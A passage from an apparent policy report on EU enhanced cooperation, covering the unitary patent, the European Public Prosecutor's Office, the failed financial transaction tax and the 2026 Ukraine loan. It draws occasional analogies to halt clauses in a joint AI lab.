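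In the Court's defence, judges cannot reliably tell whether 27 governments might have reached a compromise with another year of talks. A few impatient states also cannot authorise themselves to go ahead, and the 2015 judgment shows that a state that stays out can still get the Court to rule on the rules themselves. But the complaint is largely right about the last-resort requirement, because a Council that keeps a decent record of failed talks is unlikely to lose a challenge on that point.

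### Italy joins, and Germany holds up the start

Italy joined the enhanced cooperation on 30 September 2015, less than five months after Spain's second defeat. It had signed the agreement on the new patent court in February 2013, while it was still suing the Council over the patent. Italy later gained an unplanned benefit from joining. London lost its section of the court's central division when the United Kingdom left the system after Brexit, and Milan opened one in 2024.

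The participating states created the Unified Patent Court through a separate international agreement that each of them had to ratify. The system could not start until the three states with the most European patents in 2012, including Germany, had done so. In February 2020 the German constitutional court annulled the country's first approval because parliament had not passed it with the required two-thirds majority. Parliament voted again, further complaints failed, and Germany completed its ratification in February 2023. The patent and the court both started on 1 June 2023. Spain's four years of litigation had not stopped the project, but Germany, a participating state whose ratification the others needed, delayed it for longer.

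Twenty-five member states now take part in the enhanced cooperation, all except Croatia, which joined the EU in July 2013, and Spain. But a unitary patent covers only the 18 that have also ratified the court agreement: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Romania joined most recently, in September 2024. The other seven include Poland, which was one of the twelve states that first asked for the cooperation but has not signed the court agreement.

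### How many owners use it

Owners requested unitary effect for 17.5% of the European patents granted in the system's first months in 2023. The share reached 28.7% in 2025, or 34,357 of 119,756 patents, according to the EPO (2026). Barker Brettell's *Three years of the Unitary Patent and Unified Patent Court* (2026) reports a share of 30.8% for 2026 so far and more than 103,000 requests since the system began, using EPO data from late August 2026.

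The EPO calls this a great success, though it runs the system and keeps half of the renewal fees. Owners still choose the conventional route for about 70% of new European patents. Some need protection in only two or three countries, for which a unitary patent may cost more. Others, as Barker Brettell notes, do not want to risk losing a patent everywhere in a single case. According to the EPO's *Communiqués* (2026), the Commission planned to deliver its own report on the system by the end of 2026.

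### What Spain still bears

Suppose a company in Valencia sells pumps in Spain, France and Germany, and a German competitor believes that they infringe its patent.

A unitary patent has no effect in Spain, so the competitor can act there only if it also has a patent there, for which it must have filed a full Spanish translation. In France and Germany, the unitary patent applies to the Valencian company as it would to a French one. The competitor can bring one case before the Unified Patent Court and obtain an order that stops sales in all 18 states. The patent may be in German with an English translation, and the company can demand a Spanish version only once there is a dispute.

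If Spain's veto had stopped the project, the competitor would have had to rely on separate national patents and probably on separate lawsuits in France and Germany. Staying out protects the company in Spain but does not restore those obstacles for the competitor abroad. Sweden's case was different, since most of the drawbacks it faced over divorce had existed before the others went ahead. For Spanish exporters, a single court that can close off a market of 317 million people is a new risk.

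The new court can sometimes rule on the infringement of Spanish patents. The Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) explains that the court also has jurisdiction over conventional European patents, and that EU law lets it hear a case whenever the courts of one of its member states could. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in BSH v Electrolux that the courts of a defendant's home state may rule on the infringement of patents in other countries. A claimant could therefore ask the Unified Patent Court to stop a German company from infringing a Spanish patent granted through the EPO.

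The court has already used this power outside its own territory. In July 2025 its Mannheim division issued its first injunction relating to the United Kingdom, according to ip fray's *UPC infringement actions average 13 months, 2025 annual report reveals* (2026). It is not settled how far the power extends when a case has several defendants. The court's appeal judges referred that question to the Court of Justice in March 2026, according to the EPO's *Select Committee commends strong Unitary Patent uptake and SME engagement* (2026).

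Spanish firms can also benefit from the patent, because the participating states must offer it to outsiders on the same terms. In 2025 Spanish owners requested unitary effect for 580 of their 1,033 new European patents, or 56.1%. According to the EPO, the rate was 37.6% for German owners and 40.0% for owners from all EPO states. Small firms tend to use the unitary patent more than large ones, which may explain part of the difference. But Spanish owners who also want protection at home need a separate patent for Spain.

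Spanish is used more in the unitary patent system than Spain's government might have expected. Bird & Bird's *UPC in Brief* found in 2024 that it was the most common language for the translations required during the transitional period, at 30.0%. The likely reason is that owners who want protection in Spain have to pay for a full Spanish translation anyway and can reuse it for the unitary patent. Spain's absence therefore probably increases the use of Spanish in the system, at least until the transitional period ends.

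In May 2018, Spain's energy and digital minister, Álvaro Nadal, defended the decision to stay out. He told deputies that joining was voluntary and that only slightly more than half of the member states had done so, because the rest did not see the same advantages (Congreso de los Diputados, 2018). He was presumably counting ratifications of the court agreement, since 26 of the 28 member states were by then in the enhanced cooperation. Spain can still join at any time, but it would have to accept the language rules it fought from 2010 to 2015, and it could change them only if every other participating state agreed.

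## The European Public Prosecutor's Office: permission granted automatically

In 2017, the Council did not vote on whether a group of states could go ahead with a European prosecutor. Under Article 86 TFEU, the group had its authorisation as soon as it notified the EU institutions that it wanted to proceed. The states that opposed the prosecutor therefore could not vote against the authorisation or challenge it in court as a Council decision, whereas Spain and Italy could do both with the patent group.

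### A prosecutor for the EU budget

The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) investigates crimes against the EU's budget and prosecutes the suspects in national courts. Some involve EU spending, as when a farmer claims subsidies for land that does not exist or a builder bribes an official to win an EU-funded contract. Others involve EU income, which comes partly from customs duties and value added tax (VAT). The office handles VAT fraud only if it involves at least two member states and at least €10 million in damage.

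Before the office existed, the EU's anti-fraud body, OLAF, could investigate such cases but not prosecute anyone. It sent its findings to national prosecutors, who decided whether to act on them.

According to EPPO's *Members*, each participating state has one European Prosecutor at the central office in Luxembourg, and together they form a college under the European Chief Prosecutor. Each state also has at least two European Delegated Prosecutors, who run investigations in their own country with the national police, largely under national law. Small panels of prosecutors in Luxembourg supervise the delegated prosecutors and decide whether a case goes to trial.

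A government that joins the European Public Prosecutor's Office lets prosecutors it cannot instruct bring charges on its territory, sometimes against its own officials. This was a large change even for some states that wanted the office, such as Belgium, France and the Netherlands, where national prosecutors work in a hierarchy under the executive.

According to Telex's *Hungary joins European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026), Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán refused to join on grounds of sovereignty and the constitutional order, and pointed out that other states had stayed out. Ireland's government gave more technical reasons for not joining in an answer published by the Oireachtas (2020), the Irish parliament. It cited constitutional difficulties over the admissibility of evidence and practical difficulties with Ireland's common law system.

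### How Article 86 works

Article 86 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* first requires the Council of ministers to act unanimously, with Parliament's consent. If the ministers cannot agree unanimously, at least nine states may ask to send the draft regulation to the heads of state or government in the European Council. The ministers then suspend their work on it.

The leaders have four months to reach a consensus. If they do, they send the draft back to the ministers for adoption. If they disagree, and at least nine states want to go ahead on the basis of the draft, those states notify Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Under the treaty, their authorisation then counts as granted.

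The blocking state can also prevent agreement among the leaders, since they need a consensus. But this second refusal creates the disagreement that allows the other states to start, and they need not wait for the four months to run out.

Automatic authorisation removes the three approvals a group normally needs, from the Commission, Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council. Under Article 86, nine states could therefore go ahead even if the other 18 objected. The Council also need not find that the cooperation is a last resort, the condition Spain and Italy disputed in the patent case. An objecting state has no authorising decision to challenge, but it can still contest the regulation the group adopts.

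The group has to work from the draft that the whole Council was discussing, so it cannot use the automatic route for a quite different plan. Its members must adopt the final text unanimously, and Parliament must consent to it.

### One state's brake on a criminal law

The treaty applies the same sequence to two emergency brakes. Articles 82 and 83 let Parliament and the Council, which decides by qualified majority, set minimum rules on criminal procedure and the definition of serious crimes. But under Articles 82(3) and 83(3), in *Part Three Union Policies and Internal Actions*, a single government can have the procedure suspended if it considers that a draft directive would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. The draft then goes to the European Council. If the leaders reach a consensus within four months, the procedure resumes. If they disagree, nine or more states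 can go ahead with automatic authorisation.

These brakes are the closest precedent in EU law for a halt right in a joint AI lab. A government that uses a brake, unlike one with a veto, can stop a proposal even when the others have the votes to pass it, just as a lab member would stop a training run that the rest want to finish. It can act alone, and the other states do not vote on its reasons. *The Limitations of the Harmonisation of Criminal Law in the European Union* treats an effect on fundamental aspects of criminal justice as a real precondition, but under the treaty the objecting government is the first to judge whether it is met.

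By using the brake, the government gets a discussion among the leaders and a delay of up to four months. If the others then go ahead, it can stay outside their law but cannot prevent it.

The treaty gives an objecting state more protection in social security than in criminal law. Article 48, on social security for people who move between member states, also lets one government suspend a proposal for up to four months. But if the leaders take no action in that time, the proposal lapses, whereas in criminal law their failure to agree lets the other states continue. If the founders of a joint lab put a time limit in its halt clause, they would have to choose which of these happens when the time runs out.

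No government appears to have used either of the criminal-law brakes, so there is no record of how the other states would respond. But the Article 86 procedure has been completed once.

### From the 2013 proposal to the 2017 regulation

The Commission proposed the office on 17 July 2013. National parliaments can object that the EU should leave a matter to its member states. Each parliament has two votes, and on a proposal of this kind a quarter of the votes was enough to make the Commission reconsider. Fourteen chambers from eleven states objected, casting 18 of the 56 votes. Some thought national prosecutors could do the job, and others thought the plan gave the central office too much power. The Commission reviewed the proposal and decided that November to keep it unchanged.

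The Commission wanted a small central office with sole responsibility for these crimes. Over more than three years of talks, ministers replaced this with a college that has a prosecutor from every participating state, and they let national prosecutors keep some of the cases. The doubters influenced the design, though several still did not want to join.

On 7 February 2017 the Council recorded that it was not unanimous. A week later, seventeen states asked for the draft to be sent to the European Council. The leaders discussed it on 9 March but disagreed. On 3 April sixteen states gave notice that they would go ahead, and their authorisation took effect that day, eight weeks after the Council recorded the deadlock. The equivalent step had taken four months for the patent and more than two years for divorce.

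Automatic authorisation may also have spared the group a vote it could have lost. The sixteen were a large enough share of the 28 member states at the time, but they had only about 56% of the EU's population, short of the required 65%. They would have needed support from a large state outside the group, such as Italy, which had held back because it thought the planned office too weak. Latvia, Estonia, Austria and Italy joined by the end of June, bringing the group to twenty states with about 70% of the population, so it could probably have won an ordinary vote by the summer.

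Parliament consented on 5 October 2017 by 456 votes to 115, with 60 abstentions. The twenty founding members adopted Regulation 2017/1939 a week later. Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom had opt-outs from EU justice measures. Sweden, Poland, Hungary, the Netherlands and Malta could have taken part but chose not to.

The Netherlands and Malta changed their minds and joined in 2018, so the office had 22 participating states when it began work on 1 June 2021. The government of Slovenia, one of the 22, had cancelled the selection of its delegated prosecutors a few days earlier and did not send any until November. The office opened without them and had nobody to run investigations in Slovenia. As with Germany and the patent court, a participating state could delay part of the work in a way that an outsider could not.

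Poland joined in February 2024, after a change of government, and Sweden followed in July. Hungary became the 25th participating state in 2026. Kreilinger and Wolfstädter (2017) described enhanced cooperation as a tool meant to lead to full integration in the long term, and the office's membership has moved in that direction.

### The results for 2025

The office had 3,602 active investigations at the end of 2025, 35% more than a year earlier, according to EPPO's *Customs and VAT fraud are reshaping the criminal ecosystem in the EU* (2026). The office estimated the damage to the EU and national budgets at €67.27 billion, up from €24.8 billion. VAT and customs fraud made up 27% of the investigations but about two thirds of the damage. During the year, the prosecutors indicted 1,438 people in 275 cases, and they report a conviction rate of close to 95%.

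These figures come from the office itself, and the damage is its investigators' estimate, which courts have not confirmed. Judges granted freezing orders for €1.13 billion in 2025, but only €288.93 million was frozen, less than half of one per cent of the estimated damage. The conviction rate covers only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so it partly reflects their caution. The growth in new cases is better evidence that the office is finding fraud, especially since national authorities sent it 2,107 reports in 2025 and private parties sent another 4,629.

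The caseload is spread very unevenly across the participating states. Italy accounted for 991 of the investigations and €28.71 billion of the estimated damage, according to EPPO's *2025 Annual Report*. Poland had 92 investigations and Sweden had 20. Part of the difference probably comes from how hard the national police look for fraud, because the delegated prosecutors depend on them.

### When a case leads to Dublin

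About 27% of the investigations have a cross-border dimension, and some lead to states that don't participate. The office can prosecute fraud committed at least partly in a participating state, and it can sometimes pursue citizens of a participating state for crimes committed elsewhere. Denmark doesn't participate, so Danish prosecutors handle cases in which Danes defraud the EU entirely within Denmark.

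A typical cross-border case is carousel fraud, in which companies in different countries sell the same goods to each other in a circle and one of them disappears with the VAT it has collected. If a delegated prosecutor in Munich needs bank records from Milan, an Italian delegated prosecutor, who belongs to the same office, can obtain them. If the records are in Dublin, the Munich prosecutor must ask the Irish authorities for help, as a prosecutor from any other member state would.

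The legal basis for such a request is a set of older EU agreements. EPPO's *International cooperation* explains that the participating states have named the office as a competent authority under them, which allows it to ask Denmark and Ireland to provide evidence and freeze assets. If the suspect flees to Dublin, the prosecutor can issue a European Arrest Warrant, and an Irish court decides whether to hand the suspect over. But neither Ireland nor Denmark took part in the EU's 2014 law on cross-border evidence or its 2018 law on freezing orders when the others adopted them, so the office has had to rely on earlier, slower procedures.

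Europaudvalget's *How is the European Public Prosecutor Office beneficial* (2025), a briefing note for the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, claims that steps which take weeks or months in traditional cooperation take hours or days within the group. The note is written to promote the office, so it may be comparing the best cases with the worst. It is still plausible that cooperation is faster within the group, since a request to a colleague skips the formalities between two national authorities.

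The older procedures also work only if the other state is willing. In February 2022 the office complained to the Commission that Poland, then outside the group, was refusing to cooperate, so the office could not obtain evidence in more than 20 cross-border investigations. Poland replied that its law did not recognise the office as an authority it could assist. The treaty forbids non-participating states to impede an enhanced cooperation, but the office did not obtain the evidence through that rule. Laura Codruța Kövesi, the first European Chief Prosecutor, also found Ireland's cooperation lacking, according to the law firm William Fry. Relations with other non-participating states were easier, at least formally. The office had a working arrangement with Hungary's prosecutor general from April 2021 and has had one with the Danish justice ministry since August 2023.

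Member states can benefit from the office without joining it. According to the Danish briefing note, Denmark does not help finance the office but benefits when the office recovers customs duties and VAT, because member states then contribute less to the EU budget. The office has also pursued importers who avoid duties by declaring Chinese e-bikes as products of another country. These importers undercut Danish manufacturers too.

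More effective prosecution inside the group may also harm countries outside it, by giving criminals a reason to move there. Billy Kelleher, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that gangs could shift their operations to Ireland for this reason (Cox, *Risk of EU crime gangs moving operations to Ireland, MEP warns*). In June 2026 an EU prosecutor described Ireland as a hub for shell companies used in cross-border tax fraud (The Irish Times, *Ireland a hub for shell companies facilitating cross-border tax frauds*, 2026). If gangs were moving to Ireland to avoid the office, that would be a clear case of spill-over, but the evidence is thin. Ireland attracted shell companies for other reasons long before 2021, and the office has an interest in persuading Ireland to join.

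### Hungary, Ireland and Denmark in late 2026

Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, asked to join the office in late May 2026. During the same visit to Brussels, he and the Commission agreed on the release of €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds, although Telex reports that joining was not officially a condition. The Commission confirmed Hungary's participation on 10 July, effective 2 August.

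The office has not yet started work in Hungary. According to EPPO's *Hungary*, it can start only on the twentieth day after the Council appoints a Hungarian European Prosecutor from three candidates. Sereg (2026), in *Tizenegy magyar európai ügyészt keresnek, akiket a kormány sem utasíthat*, expected the set-up to begin in early 2027, with ten delegated prosecutors in Hungary. A draft law on their selection would let judges apply as well.

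At the Hungarian government's request, the office will be able to investigate crimes committed in Hungary since it opened on 1 June 2021. Orbán's refusal to join kept European prosecutors out of the country for five years, but a government can keep its country out of an enhanced cooperation only while it is in power. His refusal therefore gave no lasting protection to anyone who defrauded the EU in Hungary during those years.

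Now that Hungary has joined, every state without an opt-out takes part, so the regulation has been an ordinary act of EU law since 2 August, according to Wahl, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. New EU members will therefore no longer be free to stay out of the office.

Ireland can opt in to individual justice measures and has told the office that it firmly intends to join. Its justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, said in July 2026 that he expected the necessary legislation to be complete by 2027.

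Denmark's opt-out does not allow it to choose measures one by one. In 2015 Danish voters rejected a plan to replace it with an arrangement like Ireland's. B.T.'s *Regeringen åbner for afstemning om retsforbeholdet* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, suggested in June 2026 that the new government's review of cross-border crime could lead to another referendum. But B.T.'s *Mette F.: Vi har ingen planer om folkeafstemning om retsforbeholdet* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, told parliament on 12 August that the government had no plans for one. She also promised to do nothing that could weaken Denmark's control over immigration, which the opt-out also covers.

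## The financial transaction tax: a group that never acted

In January 2013 the Council authorised eleven member states to create a common tax on financial transactions. The United Kingdom, which was outside the group, went to court to stop them and lost. The tax still failed because the eleven could not agree on it.

A financial transaction tax is a small charge on each trade in shares, bonds or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price). The idea gained support after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks with public money. In September 2011 the Commission proposed a tax for the whole Union, to make the financial sector contribute more and to discourage trades of little economic use.

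Each state had a veto over the tax, as with other indirect taxes. The United Kingdom had the most to lose, since London was Europe's largest financial centre. Sweden had taxed share trades through Swedish brokers between 1984 and 1991, and much of the trading had moved to London. Ministers concluded in June and July 2012 that they would not agree on the tax in the foreseeable future.

### How a trade in London could be taxed

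Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* gives the minimum rate as 0.1% for most trades and 0.01% for derivatives. Each financial institution in a trade owed the tax, so a sale between two banks was taxed twice. For derivatives, the rate applied to the notional amount, the sum on which the contract is based.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive implementing enhanced cooperation* (2013) covered nearly every kind of financial instrument, whether traded on or off an exchange, because traders could otherwise switch to an untaxed substitute. It would have taxed gross transactions, so a bank that bought and sold the same shares in one day would have paid on both trades. It exempted spot currency trades.

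An institution generally paid the tax in the participating state where it was established, but two other rules treated some institutions outside the group as established inside it. Under the counterparty principle, a London bank counted as established in Germany for any trade with a person or firm established there. Under the issuance principle, it counted as established in Germany if it traded a security issued there and no other rule made it taxable. The Commission added the issuance principle in 2013 because the eleven states wanted to prevent evasion. A bank would gain less by moving its traders to London if their trades in German shares were still taxable.

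Suppose a London bank buys €10 million of shares in an American company from a bank in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt bank owes Germany 0.1% of the price, or €10,000. Because of the counterparty principle, the London bank also owes Germany €10,000. If the London bank buys the same shares from another London bank, neither owes anything.

Suppose the two London banks trade €10 million of shares in a German carmaker. Each would owe Germany €10,000 under the issuance principle, although neither is based in a participating state and the trade takes place in London. For a derivative issued in Germany with a notional amount of €10 million, each would owe €1,000. A bank could avoid the tax only by proving that the trade had no economic link with any participating state.

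The issuance principle had a precedent in the United Kingdom, which charges 0.5% on most purchases of shares in British companies, wherever the buyer is. The counterparty principle was harder to defend. Under it, a London bank could owe German tax on American shares just because the seller was based in Germany. The Commission argued that banks outside the group would benefit overall, since they would deal with one common tax instead of several national ones. That was somewhat reassuring for a bank that already traded heavily in Paris or Milan, but not for the British government, which would receive none of the revenue.

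### An authorisation that the outsiders could have blocked

By October 2012 seven states (Belgium, Germany, Greece, France, Austria, Portugal and Slovenia) had asked for enhanced cooperation, two fewer than the minimum of nine. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, Estonia, Spain, Italy and Slovakia said they would soon do the same. Parliament consented on 12 December, and the Council authorised the eleven states to go ahead on 22 January 2013.

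The sixteen states outside the group could have blocked its authorisation, since they held 170 weighted votes and only 91 were needed. But twelve of them voted in favour. The other four, the United Kingdom, Luxembourg, Malta and the Czech Republic, abstained, and they held only 48 votes between them.

None of them had seen the rules they were allowing the group to negotiate. The 2011 proposal contained the counterparty principle, but the Commission did not publish the version that added the issuance principle until 14 February, three weeks after the vote.

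### The United Kingdom's two claims

In April 2013 the United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation, in Case C-209/13. According to TaxLive's summary of the application, the government's first claim, about effects outside the group, relied on Article 327, which requires the group to respect the rights of non-participating states, and on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Those rules generally require some connection between a state and the people it taxes. The government argued that the counterparty and issuance principles would let the eleven participating states tax institutions and trades that belonged to other countries' tax systems.

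The second claim concerned costs, which Article 332 leaves largely to the participating states. But EU law requires national tax authorities to exchange information and help one another recover unpaid tax. If the London bank in the example refused to pay its €10,000, Germany could ask the British authorities to help collect it. British taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of running a tax their government had rejected.

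The Court dismissed the case on 30 April 2014 without deciding whether either complaint was justified. According to its press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *CJEU rules on UK appeal against draft plans for FTT* (2014), the United Kingdom was challenging elements of a future tax, while the Council had only authorised eleven states to create one. The two disputed principles appeared in the Commission's proposals, which the Council had not adopted. The claim about costs failed for a similar reason. CMS's *ECJ* (2014) notes that the authorisation contained nothing on expenditure, so the Court could not examine the question before the tax existed.

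### When an outsider can get a ruling

The United Kingdom had a good reason to sue early. A member state has about two months after the publication of an EU act to challenge it. If the government had waited to challenge the tax itself, the Court might have held that the complaint was really about the authorisation and had come too late. According to European Sources Online's *Judgment in ECJ C-209/13 United Kingdom v Council* (2014), the government described the case as a precaution against that risk. The Court removed the risk by holding that these objections were about the tax.

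But the judgment left a long period in which a non-participating state could not get a ruling on spill-over. The state could challenge the authorisation, but not on the ground that the eventual rules would harm it, and it could not challenge the Commission's proposal, because a proposal has no legal effect. It could challenge the rules once the group had adopted them, but a lawsuit does not suspend an EU act unless the Court orders it. The British case took a year, and Spain's challenge to the patent regulations took two. London banks could therefore have been paying the tax before the Court decided whether it was lawful.

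This is tolerable for a tax, because banks could reclaim the money if the Court annulled the rules. It would be much worse for irreversible harm, such as a serious accident with an AI system.

The Court's caution also looks better in hindsight, because the participating states later turned to a much narrower tax. A ruling on the counterparty principle in 2014 would have settled the legality of a plan they never adopted. But banks and governments outside the group had to prepare for that plan without knowing whether it was lawful.

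They did get one legal assessment of the substance in September 2013, when the Council's legal service, which advises the ministers, gave an opinion on the counterparty principle. It concluded that the rule went beyond what customary international law allowed, breached Article 327 by infringing the tax powers of non-participating states, and would discriminate against those states and distort competition. The Commission disagreed, and the opinion was not binding, but it made clear to the eleven that the Court might annul their tax after they had begun to collect it. The opinion probably helped the United Kingdom more than the lawsuit did.

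### Why the eleven never agreed

The authorisation took away the United Kingdom's veto over the tax, but each of the eleven still had one.

The states disagreed first about what to tax. Banks often borrow money overnight through repos, in which they sell bonds and agree to buy them back the next day. The Commission's proposal counted each repo as one taxable transaction, so a bank that renewed such a loan every working day would pay 0.1% about 250 times a year, or about 25% of the sum borrowed. Few banks would have kept borrowing this way. Governments also worried that a tax on bond trading would make their own borrowing more expensive, and Belgium wanted to protect pension funds.

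In May 2014 ten of the eleven announced that they would begin by taxing shares and some derivatives. Starting with a narrow tax would let them measure its effect on the markets before broadening it, according to Parltrack. They planned to have the tax in place by January 2016 but missed that date.

A narrower tax made the second disagreement, over revenue, harder to settle. The Commission had expected its version to raise €30 billion to €35 billion a year across the eleven states. A tax mainly on shares would raise far less, and if each state taxed the shares of its own companies, most of the money would go to countries with many large listed firms, such as France and Germany. Estonia had very few such firms, and its government feared that the tax might cost more to collect than it brought in. It refused to endorse the outline that the other ten states published in December 2015.

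Estonia left the group in March 2016. The treaties have no general procedure for leaving an enhanced cooperation, but the group had adopted no common rules for Estonia to withdraw from. Its departure left ten states, one more than the minimum for an authorisation.

France and Germany tried again in 2018 with a model based on the French national tax, which applied only to shares in large domestic companies. In December 2019 Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, circulated a draft for a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in companies worth more than €1 billion. It would have raised around €3.5 billion a year, about a tenth of the original estimate. To win over the smaller states, the group also discussed sharing some of the revenue so that each would receive a minimum amount.

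Austria, one of the first seven states to ask for enhanced cooperation, rejected the draft in January 2020. Its government objected that the tax would fall on small investors in shares and spare the speculative trading it was meant to discourage. One participating state could thus prevent the others from acting, which the United Kingdom had been unable to do from outside.

Some governments also had less need for a common tax because they had introduced their own. France had taxed share purchases since August 2012, before the authorisation. Italy followed in 2013 and Spain in 2021. These taxes depend on which company issued the shares, so they can apply even to a trade in London. The European Parliament's *A coherent tax framework for the EU's financial sector* (2026) counts at least seven member states with a financial transaction tax, each with its own scope, rate and rules. Avoiding such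 a patchwork was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing a common tax in 2011.

### Withdrawal in 2025 and 2026

In June 2023 the Commission said an agreement was unlikely in the short term, according to Baert. On 21 October 2025, in the annexes to its work programme for 2026, it listed the proposal among those it intended to withdraw within six months. The list, which the Council of the EU circulated to governments, gives the same general reasons for every item, including the proposals' age and lack of progress.

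The six months ended in April 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published a formal notice of withdrawal by early December. Such notices can be late. In the previous round, the Commission announced its intentions in February 2025 and published the final list in October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025). On 7 July 2026 Parliament, which had long supported the tax, noted the planned withdrawal and acknowledged that neither the whole Council nor the smaller group had made progress.

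Withdrawing the proposal would not repeal the authorisation of January 2013. The Commission could in principle present a new draft to the ten remaining states, but any one of them could still veto it.

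## The 2026 loan to Ukraine: a veto that survived

The 24 states that wanted to lend Ukraine €90 billion in early 2026 agreed within weeks, unlike the states that wanted a financial transaction tax. Hungary, which was outside the group, then delayed the money for two months.

The Commission first proposed a loan based on the Russian central bank's assets, which the EU has frozen. Belgium feared the legal and financial consequences and wanted the other members to share the risk without limit. On 18 December 2025, EU leaders failed to agree on that plan (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes, *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*, 2026). They decided instead that the EU would borrow the money on the capital markets. About €60 billion would go to Ukraine's defence and €30 billion to its budget. Ukraine would normally have to repay the loan only once it received war reparations from Russia.

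Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia did not want to pay for the loan. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, and his Slovak counterpart, Robert Fico, argued that more money would prolong the war, according to VOV World's *Hungary, Czech Republic, Slovakia refuse to join 90 billion euro EU loan* (2025). The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, did not oppose further EU support. The leaders agreed to use enhanced cooperation so that the loan would cost the three countries nothing.

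Exactly what Hungary had accepted that night later became important. European Pravda's *Hungary and Slovakia refuse to sign EU summit conclusions on Ukraine* (2025) reported that the two countries had not signed the text containing the loan. But the summit minutes, held by the Council of the EU, describe two separate decisions. The European Council as a whole agreed to the loan, its backing by the EU budget and the exemption for the three states. Only 25 leaders supported a second text, on repayment and the frozen assets.

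### Three acts and two voting rules

The group moved faster than any earlier group. Its 24 members asked for enhanced cooperation within days, and the Commission proposed authorising it on 23 December. Parliament consented on 21 January by 499 votes to 135, and the Council gave its authorisation on 29 January, six weeks after the summit. By then the Commission had also proposed the three laws the loan required.

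| Act | Purpose | Vote in the Council | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan regulation | Creates the loan and sets its conditions | Qualified majority of the 24 participating states | 24 February 2026 |
| Ukraine Facility amendment | Lets some of the money pass through an existing aid programme | Qualified majority of all 27 states | 24 February 2026 |
| Budget amendment | Lets the EU budget guarantee the loan and pay the interest | Unanimity of all 27 states | 23 April 2026 |

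Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia had no veto over the loan itself. Financial aid to countries outside the EU needs only a qualified majority, so the other 24 member states could have outvoted them and passed the loan as an ordinary EU law. Enhanced cooperation mainly spared the three states the cost, whereas in the earlier cases a group used it to get round a veto on the rules it wanted.

The three had a bargaining position because the loan required an amendment to the EU's long-term budget. That budget limits spending over seven years, and a separate, higher limit caps what the Union may collect from its members. The gap between the two limits is called the headroom. If the EU has to repay its lenders before Ukraine has repaid the loan, it can ask its members for more money, up to the higher limit. The budget did not yet allow the headroom to back this loan.

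The draft amendment, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2093* (2026), allowed the Union to use the headroom for up to €90 billion and created a reserve to pay interest if other budget money ran out. Under Article 312 TFEU, such a change requires the agreement of all 27 states. According to Agence Europe's *Procedure leading to implementation of loan to Ukraine backed by EU budget* (2025), this had seemed unattainable until the last hours of the summit, when the leaders of the three states approved the change. They presumably did so in exchange for the exemption from the costs.

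### What the three states are spared

The EU budget pays the interest on the money the Union borrows, so Ukraine does not have to. The budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, expected this to cost about €1 billion in 2027 and an average of €3 billion a year from 2028. In unfavourable conditions the annual cost could reach €4.1 billion, according to *Piotr Serafin explains to MEPs how EU will finance interest on loan* (Paquiry, 2026). Agence Europe put the total at around €20 billion.

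All 27 states pay into that budget. *Regulation (EU) 2026/467* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which established the loan, entitles each non-participating state to an adjustment of its contribution, so that only the participating states bear the cost. The adjustment covers the interest and any money the Union has to pay under the guarantee.

The three states' combined share is 3.74%, according to Agence Europe. If interest came to €3 billion in a year, they would together save about €112 million, which the other 24 would pay. If the EU had to repay the full €90 billion itself, the exemption would save them about €3.4 billion.

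States that stay out of the loan can still get some of its benefits. Ukraine is supposed to spend the defence money mainly on products made in Ukraine, the EU and a few neighbouring countries. It can also buy arms through an agreement with a non-participating state if that state accepts the loan's rules. Czechia, which has a large arms industry, could therefore earn money from a loan it does not help to guarantee.

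### The dispute over Russian oil

In late January 2026 oil stopped flowing through the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian crude across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. On 20 February Hungary announced that it would block the loan until deliveries resumed. That day the member states' ambassadors approved two of the three acts but did not vote on the budget amendment, which the Commission needed in order to borrow. Ministers adopted the two acts on 24 February, but Hungary refused to approve the amendment.

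The two governments disagreed about why the oil had stopped. According to DW's *Hungary threatens veto of €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian officials said Russian attacks had damaged the pipeline. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Hungary and Slovakia to complain to the Kremlin. Ukraine also offered to send oil by another route, from the port of Odesa.

Orbán maintained that no technical obstacle remained and that Ukraine was keeping the pipeline shut for political reasons. Telex's *Orbán on why he no longer supports a decision he previously approved* (2026) reports that his minister for EU affairs said the pipeline had been operational since mid-February, and that his foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, called the Russian attack a "huge lie".

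Neither account seems fully reliable. *Oil for a loan* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, notes that satellite images confirmed a Russian attack on a pumping station at Brody. But it questions how serious the damage was and why repairs took so long, since Ukraine refused to let outside observers, including EU representatives, inspect the site. Many Ukrainians had wanted to end the transit of Russian oil for good, and OSW believes the government tried to use the damage to do so.

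Hungary was not about to run out of fuel. Orbán said that supplies were secure after the government released 250,000 tonnes from its reserves, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary to block €90bn EU loan for Ukraine* (2026). More oil could come by sea and through a pipeline from Croatia. Orbán also faced an election on 12 April and was campaigning against Ukraine, so blocking the loan was politically useful to him at home whether or not the usual pipeline was working.

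### A promise without a vote

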